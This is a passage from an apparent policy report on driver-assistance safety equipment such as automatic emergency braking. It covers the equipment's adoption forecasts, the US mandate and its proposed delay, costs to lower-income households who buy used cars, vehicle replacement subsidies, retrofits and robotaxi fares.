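Slow fleet turnover does the most harm to systems that work only when both cars have them. The first buyers get almost no benefit, which gives other people little reason to buy them. Unequal ownership also matters more for these systems. If a third of lower-income households' cars and half of higher-income households' cars had such a system, it would work in 11% of encounters between two lower-income drivers and 25% of encounters between two higher-income drivers.

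### The forecast to 2050

In a study for the AAA Foundation, Naumann and colleagues estimated that driver assistance will prevent 249,400 deaths on American roads between 2021 and 2050, or 22% of those that would otherwise happen. The estimate falls to 152,100 if people buy and use the equipment less than expected, and rises to 298,300 if they buy and use it more.

Their model simulates future crashes by sampling at random from real ones recorded between 2017 and 2019. They assume that total driving grows by 1% a year. For each crash, the model multiplies the chance that a car has a given set of features, the chance that they are on, and the chance that they would prevent a crash of that type in those conditions. Darkness and bad weather lower the chance of prevention. The model treats some crashes as impossible to prevent, including those in which one car drives into the side of another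 at an intersection or turns across its path. These two types account for nearly 40% of deaths in two-vehicle crashes.

In the model, as carmakers sell more equipped cars, costs fall and buyers become familiar with the technology, which increases sales further. By 2050, 54% of vehicles in the main scenario have a full set of features, including lane centering with adaptive cruise control, compared with 30% in the low scenario and 69% in the high one. Even in the low scenario, more than 95% of vehicles have at least warning systems.

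The assumption about lane centering now looks too low. More than half of new vehicles had it in model year 2023, according to PARTS figures that Business Wire published in October 2024. Most cars on the road in 2050 will be newer than that, so about half the fleet would have lane centering even if its share of new cars stopped rising. HLDI expects 24% of vehicles to have adaptive cruise control with lane centering in 2029. If that share then grew by 3 points a year, it would reach 54% around 2039, more than a decade earlier than in the forecast.

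Because cars are lasting longer, the last unequipped ones will stay on the road longer than a model based on earlier lifespans would predict.

The forecast probably overstates how many deaths the equipment prevents. In its main scenario, the equipment prevents 33.5% of all deaths in 2050. As a rough comparison, if every car had AEB, pedestrian AEB and lane centering that worked as well as in the PARTS data, these systems would prevent about a fifth of the fatal and serious crashes in the table's three categories. They would prevent a smaller share of all fatal and serious crashes, because many are of other kinds, such as side impacts at intersections.

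Naumann and colleagues also count other features, such as blind spot warning, and assume that all of them improve by 2050. AEB has improved since 2015, but preventing a third of all deaths would require far better performance with pedestrians and cars leaving the road. The model also gives every car in a crash the fleet's average chance of having the equipment, so it would overestimate the benefit if drivers of older cars have more than their share of crashes.

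More than half of the predicted 30-year benefit comes in the last decade. In the model, driver assistance prevents 5,800 deaths in 2030, 11,000 in 2040 and 14,700 in 2050. (The report's text gives 16,500 for 2050, but that number is from the high scenario.) If each year's benefit came one year earlier, the 30-year total would lose the small benefit of 2021 and gain that of 2051, so roughly 14,000 more deaths would be prevented. This is a rough estimate of how many more people would die if the benefits were delayed by a year, though the number would be lower if the systems improve more slowly than the model assumes.

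Even so, annual deaths in the main scenario would fall only from 30,100 in 2030 to 29,200 in 2050, because more driving offsets most of the additional benefit. The baseline is also uncertain. PARTS cites 40,901 traffic deaths in 2023, more than in any of the years from which the model draws its crashes. Changes in how people drive can outweigh several years of improvements in equipment.

### Crash deaths by income

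National death records don't include income, so researchers use education or neighborhood poverty instead. *Trends in Socioeconomic Inequalities in Motor Vehicle Accident Deaths in the United States* (Harper, Charters and Strumpf, 2015) compared adults aged 25 and over by education. In 1995, the death rate at the bottom of the education distribution was 2.4 times as high as at the top. By 2010, it was 4.3 times as high, mainly because deaths had fallen much more among better-educated people.

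Almost no cars had AEB in 2010, so it cannot explain the widening gap. Better crashworthiness and stability control may explain part of it, since both reached better-off households first. Differences in seat belt use, roads and access to hospitals could also have contributed.

*Examining Traffic Safety across Communities* (Ryan, Hurwitz and colleagues, 2025) compared counties across the country and neighborhoods in Arizona, Maryland, North Carolina and Oregon. Higher poverty rates consistently went with higher crash risk, but the link with race varied from state to state. Officials and researchers interviewed for the study said that lower-income communities often have worse roads and sidewalks and rely more on riskier ways of getting around. Like the studies of equipment by ZIP code, this one compares places, so it cannot show the risk to individual poor households or how much of that risk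 comes from their cars.

A safety system can save more lives per 100,000 people in a group with a higher risk of death, even if fewer of that group's cars have it. Suppose that, without the system, crashes would kill 12 of every 100,000 lower-income car occupants a year and 6 of every 100,000 higher-income ones. The system is in 33% of the first group's cars and 50% of the second's, and it prevents a fifth of the deaths in cars that have it. It then saves 0.8 lives per 100,000 in the lower-income group and 0.6 in the higher-income group. However, the relative gap between the groups widens slightly, with the lower-income death rate going from 2 times the higher-income rate to about 2.1 times.

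If lower-income households had the system in half their cars too, it would save 1.2 lives per 100,000 people in their group. Each additional equipped car would prevent twice as many occupant deaths in the lower-income group as in the higher-income group. This difference would be smaller if much of the lower-income group's extra risk came from causes the system does little to address, such as driving without a seat belt.

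## Mandatory equipment and who pays for it

Requiring safety equipment on every new car can get more of it to lower-income households, because the first buyer no longer decides what later owners get. When automatic emergency braking (AEB) was optional, first buyers declined it on about 56% of the cars that offered it. Under a mandate, all of those cars would have had it, including the basic trims that are usually cheapest to buy used.

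A mandate does not add equipment to cars already on the road. If a requirement takes effect in September 2029, a household that buys 12-year-old cars will not get one built under it until about 2041. A mandate also has less effect if carmakers have already made the equipment standard, as most American carmakers had done with automatic emergency braking before any federal rule required it.

### From a pledge to a federal rule

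In March 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the American market agreed with IIHS and NHTSA to make automatic emergency braking (AEB) standard on nearly all their vehicles. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), each company would put AEB on at least 95% of its vehicles rated at up to 8,500 pounds in the production year starting in September 2022, and on 95% of those up to 10,000 pounds by 2026. All 20 have now met both targets. Stellantis was the last to do so, putting AEB on every heavy pickup and van it built in the year to August 2026.

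The pledge set a low standard. In tests at 12 and 25 mph, a system had to slow the car by 10 mph in one test or by 5 mph in both. A car that braked from 25 to 15 mph and then hit the target would pass. According to NHTSA, the vast majority of crash deaths and injuries happen at speeds above 25 mph. Many current systems far exceed the pledge's standard, but carmakers do not have to sell them.

In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to require AEB. The agency issued the rule in May 2024 and gave large carmakers until September 2029 to comply. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, attached the rule's text to its court challenge, *Petition for Review* (2025). Under the rule, a car must stop without touching the vehicle ahead from speeds of up to 50 mph if the driver does nothing, and up to 62 mph if the driver brakes too weakly. It must also avoid pedestrian dummies in daylight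 and in the dark. At higher speeds, up to 90 mph for vehicles ahead and 45 mph for pedestrians, the system must brake but does not have to prevent the crash.

Two other requirements would help later owners. Carmakers may not install a button whose only purpose is to turn AEB off, and the car must warn the driver when a fault stops AEB from working properly. A third owner would therefore be more likely to know about a broken sensor, but would still have to pay for the repair.

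### Expected costs and lives saved

NHTSA expects the rule to prevent at least 362 deaths and 24,321 injuries a year beyond those existing systems prevent. These are the deaths and injuries that one year's new cars would prevent over their lifetimes, so the country would reach those yearly totals only once nearly every car complied. A year after the deadline, when about 5.5% of the fleet would be covered, the rule would prevent roughly 20 deaths a year.

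The estimated cost is $354 million a year in 2020 dollars, or about $22 for each of 16 million new vehicles. NHTSA assumes that every car needs better software, at about $18 each, and that 5% also need a radar as a second sensor, at about $90. The estimated benefits are $390 to $480 per car, depending on how heavily the agency discounts future years.

NHTSA also compared the rule with weaker and stricter versions. The table counts injuries as fractions of a life according to their severity.

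| What AEB must respond to | Equivalent lives saved a year | Benefits minus costs |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles ahead only | 314–388 | $3.4–4.3 billion |
| Also pedestrians in daylight | 384–473 | $4.2–5.3 billion |
| Also pedestrians in the dark (the version chosen) | 517–638 | $5.8–7.3 billion |
| Also pedestrians when the car is turning | 555–684 | $4.2–5.7 billion |

The strictest version would save the most lives, but NHTSA assumed that cars would need two more cameras to meet it. The requirement to work in the dark accounts for about a quarter of the lives saved by the chosen version, and carmakers are finding it one of the hardest parts to meet.

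### The court case and the proposed delay

Carmakers asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule in June 2024. That November, the agency clarified the requirements for warning signals and corrected an error in one pedestrian test, but denied the other requests (Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024)). On January 17, 2025, three days before the Trump administration took office and froze pending regulations, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. The court paused the case in February at the government's request, and it was still paused in April 2026 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026)).

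On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying the automatic emergency braking deadline to September 2031 for large carmakers and September 2032 for small ones. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts the change, although the press release is titled *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The public has 60 days after the proposal's publication to comment.

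The agency's reason is that in preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. It is also asking for evidence on cars that brake when nothing is in the way. This false braking is a reasonable concern because the rule bans an off button, which would leave drivers with no simple way to stop it.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. It notes that 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic emergency braking (AEB) and that carmakers had more than five years to comply. The first point is weak, because a system that slows a car from 25 to 15 mph may fall far short of stopping one travelling at 50 mph.

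The test results also cast doubt on the $22 estimate, which assumes that 95% of cars will need only better software, not extra sensors. Even if every car needed the $90 radar, the cost would be about $108 per car, still well under the expected benefits, provided the radar solved the problem.

Two years of sales come to about 32 million vehicles. If none met the standard early, the delay would lead to about 720 more deaths over those vehicles' lifetimes. The true number should be lower, because NHTSA expects many models to comply before the deadline, when carmakers redesign them. The rest will still have AEB, but an older or weaker version, and will reach buyers of 12-year-old cars in the early 2040s.

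### Europe's earlier requirements

The European Union required AEB sooner and required more equipment alongside it, but its tests are easier. Its General Safety Regulation, adopted in 2019, applied to newly designed models from July 2022 and to all new cars from July 2024. Besides AEB, cars must have emergency lane keeping, a drowsiness warning, a way to detect people or objects behind the car when reversing, and intelligent speed assistance, which alerts drivers who exceed the speed limit or gently slows the car. Drivers can switch off AEB and lane keeping, but both come back on the next time the car starts.

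| | American pledge | American rule | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for new cars | September 2022 | September 2029 (2031 proposed) | July 2024 |
| Share of new cars | 95% | All | All |
| Vehicle ahead | Slow by 10 mph in one test or 5 mph in both | No contact from up to 50 mph, or 62 mph if the driver brakes | No contact with a stopped car from up to about 25 mph |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | Daylight and darkness | Daylight; all new cars from July 2026 |

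The European Commission expected the regulation, which also covers trucks and buses, to save more than 25,000 lives by 2038. It is too early to tell from crash statistics whether it is on course to do so. New cars sold in Europe each year equal a little over 4% of the fleet, so by the end of 2026 only about a tenth of cars will have been sold since the July 2024 deadline. Many of those would have had automatic emergency braking anyway. EU road deaths fell slightly in 2024, to just under 20,000, but cars sold under the full requirements that year made up only about 2% of the fleet. Even if the equipment prevented a fifth of deaths involving those cars, it would have reduced total deaths by less than half a percent.

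### Safety ratings

Governments can also encourage carmakers to add equipment by rating their cars. NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program gives stars for crash protection and a checkmark for each driver-assistance system that passes its tests. When the agency added forward collision warning in 2011, about 6% of vehicles had a system that passed. By 2023, 92% did. For automatic braking, the share rose from under 5% in 2017 to more than 80% in model year 2023. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) reports these figures and credits the checkmarks with encouraging improvement. But the carmakers' pledge covered both features during most of that time, so not all of the increase can be attributed to the ratings.

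Ratings without a mandate left many new vehicles without stability control or rear cameras. Only about 70% of new vehicles had each feature while it was in the ratings program but not yet compulsory. The other 30% probably included many of the cheaper cars that lower-income households later bought used. Ratings may work even less well for pedestrian AEB because, as NHTSA argued in its 2024 rule, it protects someone other than the buyer.

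In December 2024 NHTSA decided to add pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB), lane keeping and two blind spot systems to its ratings program, and to make the program's AEB tests harder, starting in model year 2026. Carmakers asked for at least another year, partly because they had too little time to redesign cars and buy test equipment, and NHTSA moved the start to model year 2027. It still gave checkmarks to 2026 models that passed the new driver-assistance tests. In May 2026 the agency proposed adding automatic braking in reverse, according to the law firm Covington (2026). The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, a bill that also covers access to repairs, would change the ratings program further.

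### Does safety equipment make new cars unaffordable?

Critics, including some members of Congress, say advanced technology is driving up the price of new cars. In Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims*, IIHS president David Harkey instead blames power liftgates, better sound systems and more advanced engines. He points to a dozen models under $30,000 that earn his institute's top safety rating. But the carmakers' alliance said in 2024 that the federal rule on automatic emergency braking "will make vehicles more expensive".

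The rule's cost is far too small to explain high new-car prices. At $22 per car, it would add 0.04% to the average price of $51,109, and even at $108 it would add only 0.2%. The AEB that most cars already have costs more, since it needs a camera, a radar or both. But about 90% of new vehicles had AEB by 2022, so adding it cannot explain much of the increase in prices since then.

The dozen models Harkey cites show that carmakers can sell a well-equipped car for under $30,000, but not how much less it would cost without the equipment. IIHS also has a stake in the issue, because it negotiated the AEB pledge and is funded by insurers, who save money when cars crash less.

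The critics have a better case against vehicle regulation as a whole. Federal and Californian safety, emissions and fuel-economy rules issued between 1967 and 2015 add roughly $6,000 to $7,000 to the cost of building a car. That includes seat belts, airbags and catalytic converters, as well as fuel-saving technology, which drivers partly recoup by buying less fuel. Daniel Sperling and colleagues (2004) attributed slightly less than a quarter of the inflation-adjusted rise in new-car prices between 1967 and 2001 to safety and emissions rules, and much of the rest to better quality, more power and extras such as air conditioning.

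Harkey and the critics both worry that expensive new cars lead people to keep old ones that protect them less. The size of this Gruenspecht effect depends on the cost of the requirement. If a $22 increase raised used-car values by the same 0.04%, owners would scrap about 4,000 fewer cars a year, out of 13 million, based on the stronger of the two earlier estimates of how scrappage responds. A $500 requirement would keep about 90,000 more old cars on the road each year. The concern is therefore reasonable for expensive equipment but is a poor argument against the AEB rule.

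### How the cost reaches later owners

Carmakers pay for the equipment first, then try to recover the cost from buyers. Economic theory predicts that buyers eventually pay the full cost if competition is strong and every company faces the same requirement. In practice they may pay somewhat less. Gron and Swenson, in *Cost Pass-Through in the U.S. Automobile Market* (2000), studied list prices from 1984 to 1994 and found that carmakers did not pass on every cost increase in full. American companies passed on more than Asian and European ones, possibly because the foreign companies accepted lower profits to win customers. Anderson and Sherwood (2002) found that a group of emissions rules from the 1990s raised prices by about $350 a car, whereas the government had predicted costs of about $450.

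The first buyer gets back part of what they paid for the equipment when they sell the car. The next table assumes that the equipment loses value at the same rate as the rest of the car, which is worth about 66% of its original price after three years and 20% after ten. It also assumes that the car lasts 18 years and has no scrap value.

| Owner | Share of the car's life | Share of the cost | If the equipment costs $22 | If it costs $500 |
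|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (years 0–3) | 17% | 34% | $7 | $170 |
| Second (years 3–10) | 39% | 46% | $10 | $230 |
| Third (years 10–18) | 44% | 20% | $4 | $100 |

The third owner has the equipment for 44% of the car's life but pays only 20% of its purchase cost. This is a good deal for a household that buys old cars, if the equipment still works. Keeping it working can cost much more than buying it. Calibrating the camera after windshield replacements averages about $18 a year, or $144 over the third owner's eight years. Almost any camera-based AEB carries that expense, so the federal rule adds little to it, except perhaps on the few cars that gain a radar.

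Lower-income households can also start paying for required equipment before they get it, because higher new-car prices raise the price of used cars built before the mandate. A $500 requirement might add about $60 to the price of a $6,400 sedan without AEB, while a $22 requirement would add less than $3. The buyer would pay the increase immediately and wait a decade or more for a car built under the new rule.

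People without a car pay none of these costs but benefit as pedestrians. They benefit more if automatic emergency braking works in the dark, because about three-quarters of pedestrian deaths happen then.

### What a lower-income household gains

Federal agencies usually ask whether a rule's total benefits exceed its total costs. The rule can pass even if one group pays and another benefits, as long as the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers. Nobody has to actually pay that compensation. Economists call this the Kaldor-Hicks test. Some have proposed applying the test to lower-income households separately, which requires an estimate of what each income group gains:

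benefit to a group = baseline risk × effectiveness × willingness to pay

Baseline risk is the group's chance of dying or being injured without the equipment. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the equipment lowers that risk. Willingness to pay is the amount people in the group would pay for a lower risk.

Lower-income groups have a higher baseline risk of dying in a crash, at least per trip. Elisa Braver (2003) found that, per trip, men who had not finished high school were 3.5 times as likely to die as men with some education beyond it. For women, the ratio was 2.8. Poorer people make fewer trips, so the difference in risk per person is smaller.

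The simplest version of the formula uses the same effectiveness for every income group. This is reasonable only once new cars have replaced all the old ones. Until then, each group's benefit also depends on what share of its cars have the equipment, and leaving this out would overstate the early benefits, most of all for lower-income households.

Economists express willingness to pay for a lower risk of death as the value of a statistical life. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. In the AEB rule, NHTSA used the same government value, $11.6 million, for everyone.

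Measured willingness to pay for safety rises with income. Viscusi and Masterman found in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (2017) that within the United States, a 10% higher income goes with a 5 to 7% higher value of a statistical life. Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak (2010) found values nine times as high in the highest income group of workers as in the lowest. Most of this evidence comes from the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs, but Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner (2012, 2015) also found that people with lower incomes are willing to pay much less for car safety.

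The value placed on preventing a death can change which income group appears to benefit more. In the earlier example, crashes would kill 12 of every 100,000 lower-income car occupants a year and 6 of every 100,000 higher-income ones, and a system prevents a fifth of deaths in the cars that have it. The example now also assumes that the lower-income group earns $25,000, the higher-income group earns $100,000, and the value is $10 million at an income of $50,000.

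| Yearly benefit per person | Lower-income, 33% of cars equipped | Higher-income, 50% equipped | Lower-income, all equipped | Higher-income, all equipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same value for everyone | $79 | $60 | $240 | $120 |
| Value rises 6% for each 10% of income | $52 | $91 | $158 | $182 |
| Value rises in proportion to income | $40 | $120 | $120 | $240 |

The number of lives saved is the same in every row, but the higher-income group appears to benefit more if the value of a life depends on income.

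The main objection to valuing safety by willingness to pay is that someone who has to cover rent and food may be able to spend very little on a safer car, but that doesn't make their death a smaller loss. Willingness to pay also leaves out much of the benefit of automatic emergency braking, because a buyer may give little weight to the safety of the pedestrian or the driver ahead.

The argument for using lower values is strongest when poorer people pay for the equipment themselves. In the table's last row, a lower-income person in a fully equipped fleet values the protection at $120 a year. If it cost them $150 a year, they would rather keep the money, yet an analysis using the same value for everyone would count a net gain of $90. A uniform value can therefore justify making poor households buy more safety than they want. The argument is much weaker if someone else pays, such as carmakers'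 shareholders or the car's first owner.

No one has fully calculated the costs and benefits of automatic emergency braking (AEB) by income, and NHTSA's crash databases don't record income. Fuel economy is better studied. Greene and Welch (2017) concluded that lower-income households saved more on fuel, relative to their incomes, than they paid in higher car prices. But fuel savings are easier to value than safety, and the study relied on limited evidence about used-car prices.

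As a rough check on the AEB rule, NHTSA's undiscounted benefits come to about $570 per new car, or $32 a year over 18 years. The third owner's eight years would account for about $255, some of which goes to other people on the road. Valuing those benefits at a ninth as much, to match the widest gap between income groups in Kniesner and colleagues' study, gives $28, still several times the $4 that the third owner pays. If a requirement cost $500 and had the same benefits, the third owner would pay about $100. That is less than $255 but more than $28, so whether the benefits exceed the third owner's cost would depend on how much the analyst values a poorer person's safety.

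## Subsidies, retrofits and robotaxis for households with older cars

A mandate for new cars doesn't help a household that will keep its 2009 sedan for another eight years. That household would get protection sooner if a government subsidized a newer car, if the owner added equipment to the old one, or if the household used robotaxis instead. Better advice on used cars could also help some households get automatic emergency braking (AEB) for little or no extra money.

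### Cash for Clunkers

In the summer of 2009, the federal government offered $3,500 or $4,500 to people who traded in an old car with poor fuel economy for a new, more efficient one. The old car had to run, and its owner had to have registered and insured it for the previous year. Dealers then destroyed its engine. Congress wanted to stimulate the economy and save fuel. Almost no new car had automatic emergency braking then, so the program is useful here only as evidence of who responds to a voucher and how quickly.

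Gayer and Parker (2013), in *Cash for Clunkers*, report that the program's first $1 billion ran out quickly, by July 30. It ended on August 24, after 677,842 trade-ins and $2.85 billion in vouchers.

Many of those buyers would have bought a car that summer anyway. Mian and Sufi (2012), in *The Effects of Fiscal Stimulus*, compared places with many eligible old cars to places with few, and estimated that the program caused 370,000 extra purchases in July and August. But people in the places with many eligible cars then bought fewer cars over the next ten months, which offset most of the increase. Another team used Canada, which had no such program at the time, as the comparison and found 390,000 extra sales. So a little over half of the trades were extra purchases that summer, and most of those would otherwise have happened within a year.

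Green, Melzer and Parker put the number higher, at about 500,000, by comparing households that owned eligible cars with those that owned similar but ineligible ones. They concluded that the voucher worked so well because buyers could use it as a down payment. Owners who still owed money on the old car had to repay that loan first, and few of them took part.

The program mostly missed lower-income households. Gayer and Parker used a national spending survey to identify likely participants, people who had bought a new car in those two months and received exactly $3,500 or $4,500 for their old one. Their median income was about $70,000, compared with $75,000 for other new-car buyers, $53,000 for everyone who bought a new or used car, and $40,000 for all households. These figures are rough because the survey included only 53 likely participants, but one would expect this result from a voucher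 that worked only for new cars. Busse, Knittel and colleagues (2012) reported in *Did “Cash for Clunkers” Deliver?* that the average car bought under the program cost $22,592, which left more than $18,000 to pay after the voucher.

### What happens when old cars are destroyed

A traded-in car normally goes to another buyer, often a poorer one. If the government pays to have it destroyed, that buyer has to compete for the remaining cars, and their prices rise. The economist Dean Baker called this "pretty much inevitable" in 2009 and pointed to jumps in the official index of used-car prices that August and September.

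Busse and colleagues tested the idea by comparing the prices of used vehicles that resembled the typical trade-in with the prices of those that people were unlikely to trade in. They found no systematic difference during or after the program. They suggest that most owners would otherwise have kept their old cars for some time, so the program destroyed few cars that were about to go on sale. The program was also small compared with the market, destroying fewer than 700,000 cars. About 40 million used cars change hands in the United States each year, according to Jalopnik's *I Promise Used Cars Aren't More Expensive In 2025*.

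This is better evidence than Baker's, because the price index could have risen for other reasons. But the comparison would miss a price rise that spread evenly across all used cars, which could happen if people who could not find an old Ford Explorer bought an old sedan instead. A larger program could also do more damage now. Destroying one million cars in a year would add nearly 8% to the 13 million that leave the fleet anyway, and most of the destroyed cars would come from the cheapest part of the market, where dealers are already short of stock.

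### California's income-tested grants

California limits its replacement grants by income and lets people spend them on used cars. Under the California Air Resources Board's *Clean Cars 4 All* program, a household that scraps an older car can get $9,500 to $12,000 toward a plug-in hybrid or electric car up to eight years old. The larger amounts go to people in disadvantaged communities. Households can instead take $7,500 for public transit or an electric bicycle.

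Household income must be no more than three times the federal poverty level. For a family of four, that limit is close to $100,000, above the national median, so the program is also open to many middle-income households. Its purpose is to cut pollution, and its basic rules don't require AEB. The oldest cars that qualify in 2026 are from model year 2019, when AEB was still optional on some models.

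The grants reach people slowly. By November 2025 the statewide version had funded 5,900 vehicles from an allocation of $160 million, according to CARB's *Outcomes and Results for the Driving Clean Assistance Program*. That is about $27,000 per vehicle, but the true cost is probably lower because the allocation may include unspent money. An older California rebate, which covered new cars and required no trade-in, reached more than 350,000 buyers in about ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Subsidizing Replacement of Motor Vehicles*.

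Some rules exclude people who need help. Valley CAN, which handles applications in the San Joaquin Valley, does not accept a car with an unpaid loan and allows each owner only one replacement in a lifetime. Others, such as someone whose transmission has just failed, may be unable to wait for a grant. *Beyond Incentives*, a study of a California outreach campaign whose participants had a median income of $38,000, found that poorer households needed to buy sooner, probably because they were replacing a car rather than adding one.

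Scrapping also costs the household the value of its old car. DriveClean's *Driving Clean Assistance Program (DCAP)* page lists grants of up to $12,000 with scrapping and up to $7,500 without. The owner of the $6,400 sedan in the earlier example would do better with the smaller grant, since selling the car would bring the total to $13,900. Scrapping pays only if the old car is worth less than $4,500, the difference between the two grants. The option without scrapping also keeps a cheap car on the market.

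### The cost of moving one million households

The federal government could offer $10,000 vouchers to lower-income households whose cars lack AEB. If used cars lose 15% of their value a year, as in the earlier examples, a seven-year-old car costs about $16,800. A household that sold its old sedan for $6,400 and added the voucher would have $16,400, almost enough to buy one without a loan. One million vouchers would cost $10 billion, plus administration.

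The number of crashes this prevents depends on how long the households would otherwise have waited for AEB. In the earlier illustration, 67% of lower-income households' cars lack AEB in 2026, and that share halves by about 2034. A typical household without AEB would therefore get it about eight years early. Suppose that without AEB, six of every 1,000 cars hit the car ahead each year, roughly the national rate for police-recorded crashes. AEB would prevent half of these, or 3,000 crashes a year among the million cars. Over eight years, it would prevent 24,000 crashes, at a cost of about $420,000 per crash prevented.

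If the vouchers instead went mainly to people who would have bought an equipped car within a year, as happened with Cash for Clunkers, the cost would be over $3 million per crash prevented. Only about 1% of front-to-rear crashes kill or seriously injure anyone, so the vouchers would be poor value at either cost if AEB were the only benefit. But most of the $10 billion would still help poorer households by giving them more reliable cars that also protect them better in a crash. That help is the main reason to offer the vouchers, and AEB is a small part of the benefit.

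Vouchers for used cars also don't directly add any cars with AEB to the fleet. A million extra buyers would bid for the same used cars, and some of the people they outbid, probably households just above the income limit, would end up with a car that lacks AEB. The number of cars with AEB would grow only if higher used-car prices led more people to sell early and buy new. The 24,000 avoided crashes are therefore the benefit to the households with vouchers, and the benefit to the country could be much smaller.

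### What can be added to an old car

Retrofits increase the total amount of driver-assistance equipment on the road. A shop can add a rear camera or parking sensors to almost any car. A camera stuck to the windshield can track the lane lines and the car ahead, and beep when the driver drifts or gets too close. These devices need power, and some also need the car's speed, which they can get from GPS or the diagnostic port.

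Automatic braking is much harder to add. The device would have to build brake pressure while the driver's foot is off the pedal. Cars with stability control have a pump that can do this, but it is controlled by commands from the car's own computers, in formats that vary between models and that carmakers rarely publish. Many older cars without stability control have no such pump. Automatic steering is also hard to add, because a computer can turn the wheel only if the car has an electric steering motor, and many old cars have hydraulic steering. A false command could also cause a crash, so a supplier would have to test each model separately, and its customers would have little money to spend.

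A 2020 report for the European Union, *Study on the feasibility, costs and benefits of retrofitting advanced driver assistance*, examined eight retrofit systems in detail, none of which brakes or steers the car. They include forward collision warning, lane departure warning, speed limit information and automatic emergency calls.

That matters because the evidence for warnings is weaker. The table shows how the European Commission's *Road Safety Thematic Report ADAS 2021* (2021) rates the benefits of systems that only warn and systems that act.

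| Purpose | Warning only | System that acts |
|---|---|---|
| Not hitting the car ahead | Unclear | Positive |
| Staying in the lane | Unclear | Positive |
| Keeping to the speed limit | Unclear | Positive if it assists, very positive if it restricts speed |

PARTS's finding that lane departure warning alone made no measurable difference points the same way.

### Trials of added equipment

In a European trial, ordinary drivers in Germany and Sweden used adaptive cruise control and forward collision warning in hundreds of cars and trucks in normal traffic. According to the results in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *With full market penetration adaptive cruise control and forward collision warning systems* (2014), if every vehicle had both systems, the benefits would be 3.9 to 5.2 times the cost for trucks but only 0.5 to 0.7 times the cost for cars. Trucks travel far more miles a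 year, so the same device can prevent more crashes. The trial is weak evidence about a cheap windshield camera today, because the equipment was different and prices have fallen.

Later work on retrofits has also concentrated on trucks. In *Retrofitting ADAS for Enhanced Truck Safety*, Pizzicori, Piantini and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier studies, estimated costs and benefits for Italy and ran a small field test. They calculated that retrofitting Italian trucks would save more than 250 lives a year, and that the savings to society would exceed the cost of installation. Most drivers in the field test accepted the equipment, but the test was too small to show whether it reduced crashes, so the estimate of lives saved relies on effectiveness figures from other research. Retrofits could also be less effective in private cars than in trucks, because a trucking company can tell its drivers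 to leave the warnings on.

A retrofit is cheap enough to be better value than the vouchers even if it doesn't work well. Suppose a $200 device lasts five years and prevents a tenth of the crashes in which its car hits the one ahead. Fitting it to one million cars would cost $200 million and prevent about 3,000 crashes, at $67,000 each. Even if it prevented only 2% of these crashes, it would cost less per prevented crash than the vouchers. A government would first need to find out whether the devices prevent any crashes at all, and a trial with a few hundred cars would be too small to show this. At six such crashes a year per 1,000 cars, a trial would need hundreds of thousands of cars to detect a reduction of a tenth within a year.

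### Aftermarket lane centering

Kits that add lane centering rely on equipment the carmaker already installed. The best-known comes from comma.ai, a California company whose windshield device runs open-source software called openpilot. The device connects to the factory camera's wiring and sends commands to the car's steering motor and, on many models, its cruise control, but the driver still has to watch the road.

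The kit therefore works only on certain models, most of which must have factory-installed adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. It can make a 2019 car's steering smoother and more continuous, but it can't help a 2009 sedan. There is also little reason to subsidize it for safety, because even factory lane centering has shown no clear safety benefit beyond that of lane keeping.

### Where robotaxis operate

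Robotaxi passengers get the newest technology without having to buy, insure or repair a car. The operator keeps the sensors calibrated and pays for the software. If robotaxis were cheap and widespread, the adoption delay would almost disappear for the people who used them.

Waymo, the largest American operator, was open in 14 cities in September (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). By mid-October anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could order a ride through its app (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). Later that month it began adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

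Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses state regulator data to count about 51,000 Waymo rides a day in California in September, 50% more than a year earlier. That is only about one ride a day for every 770 Californians. Waymo covers parts of some large metropolitan areas but almost none of the rural counties where households without a car have the fewest alternatives.

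### Fares and the cost of an old car

The research firm Obi compared nearly 95,000 rides in San Francisco and the South Bay between late November 2025 and January 1, 2026, according to Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026). The average fares below come from This Life Mag's *Waymo Closes in on Uber and Lyft Prices* (2026). The table's prices per mile are calculated as if every ride were 4.25 miles long, Waymo's average in California in the third quarter of 2026.

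The last column compares each service with the old sedan. In the earlier example, that car costs $3,500 a year in repairs, breakdowns and lost value. Liability insurance adds $900 and registration perhaps $200. Fuel costs about 14 cents a mile, assuming 25 miles per gallon and gasoline at $3.50 a gallon. At 10,000 miles a year, the total is $6,000, or 60 cents a mile.

| Service | Average fare | Price per mile | Cheaper than the sedan below |
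|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $19.69 | $4.63 | 1,000 miles a year |
| Uber | $17.47 | $4.11 | 1,200 miles a year |
| Lyft | $15.47 | $3.64 | 1,300 miles a year |
| Tesla | $8.17 | $1.92 | 2,600 miles a year |

Waymo costs nearly eight times as much per mile as the old car. A year of commuting by Waymo, at 500 rides, would cost almost $10,000, about as much as the voucher in the earlier example. A household saves money by giving up its car for Waymo only if it travels less than about 20 miles a week.

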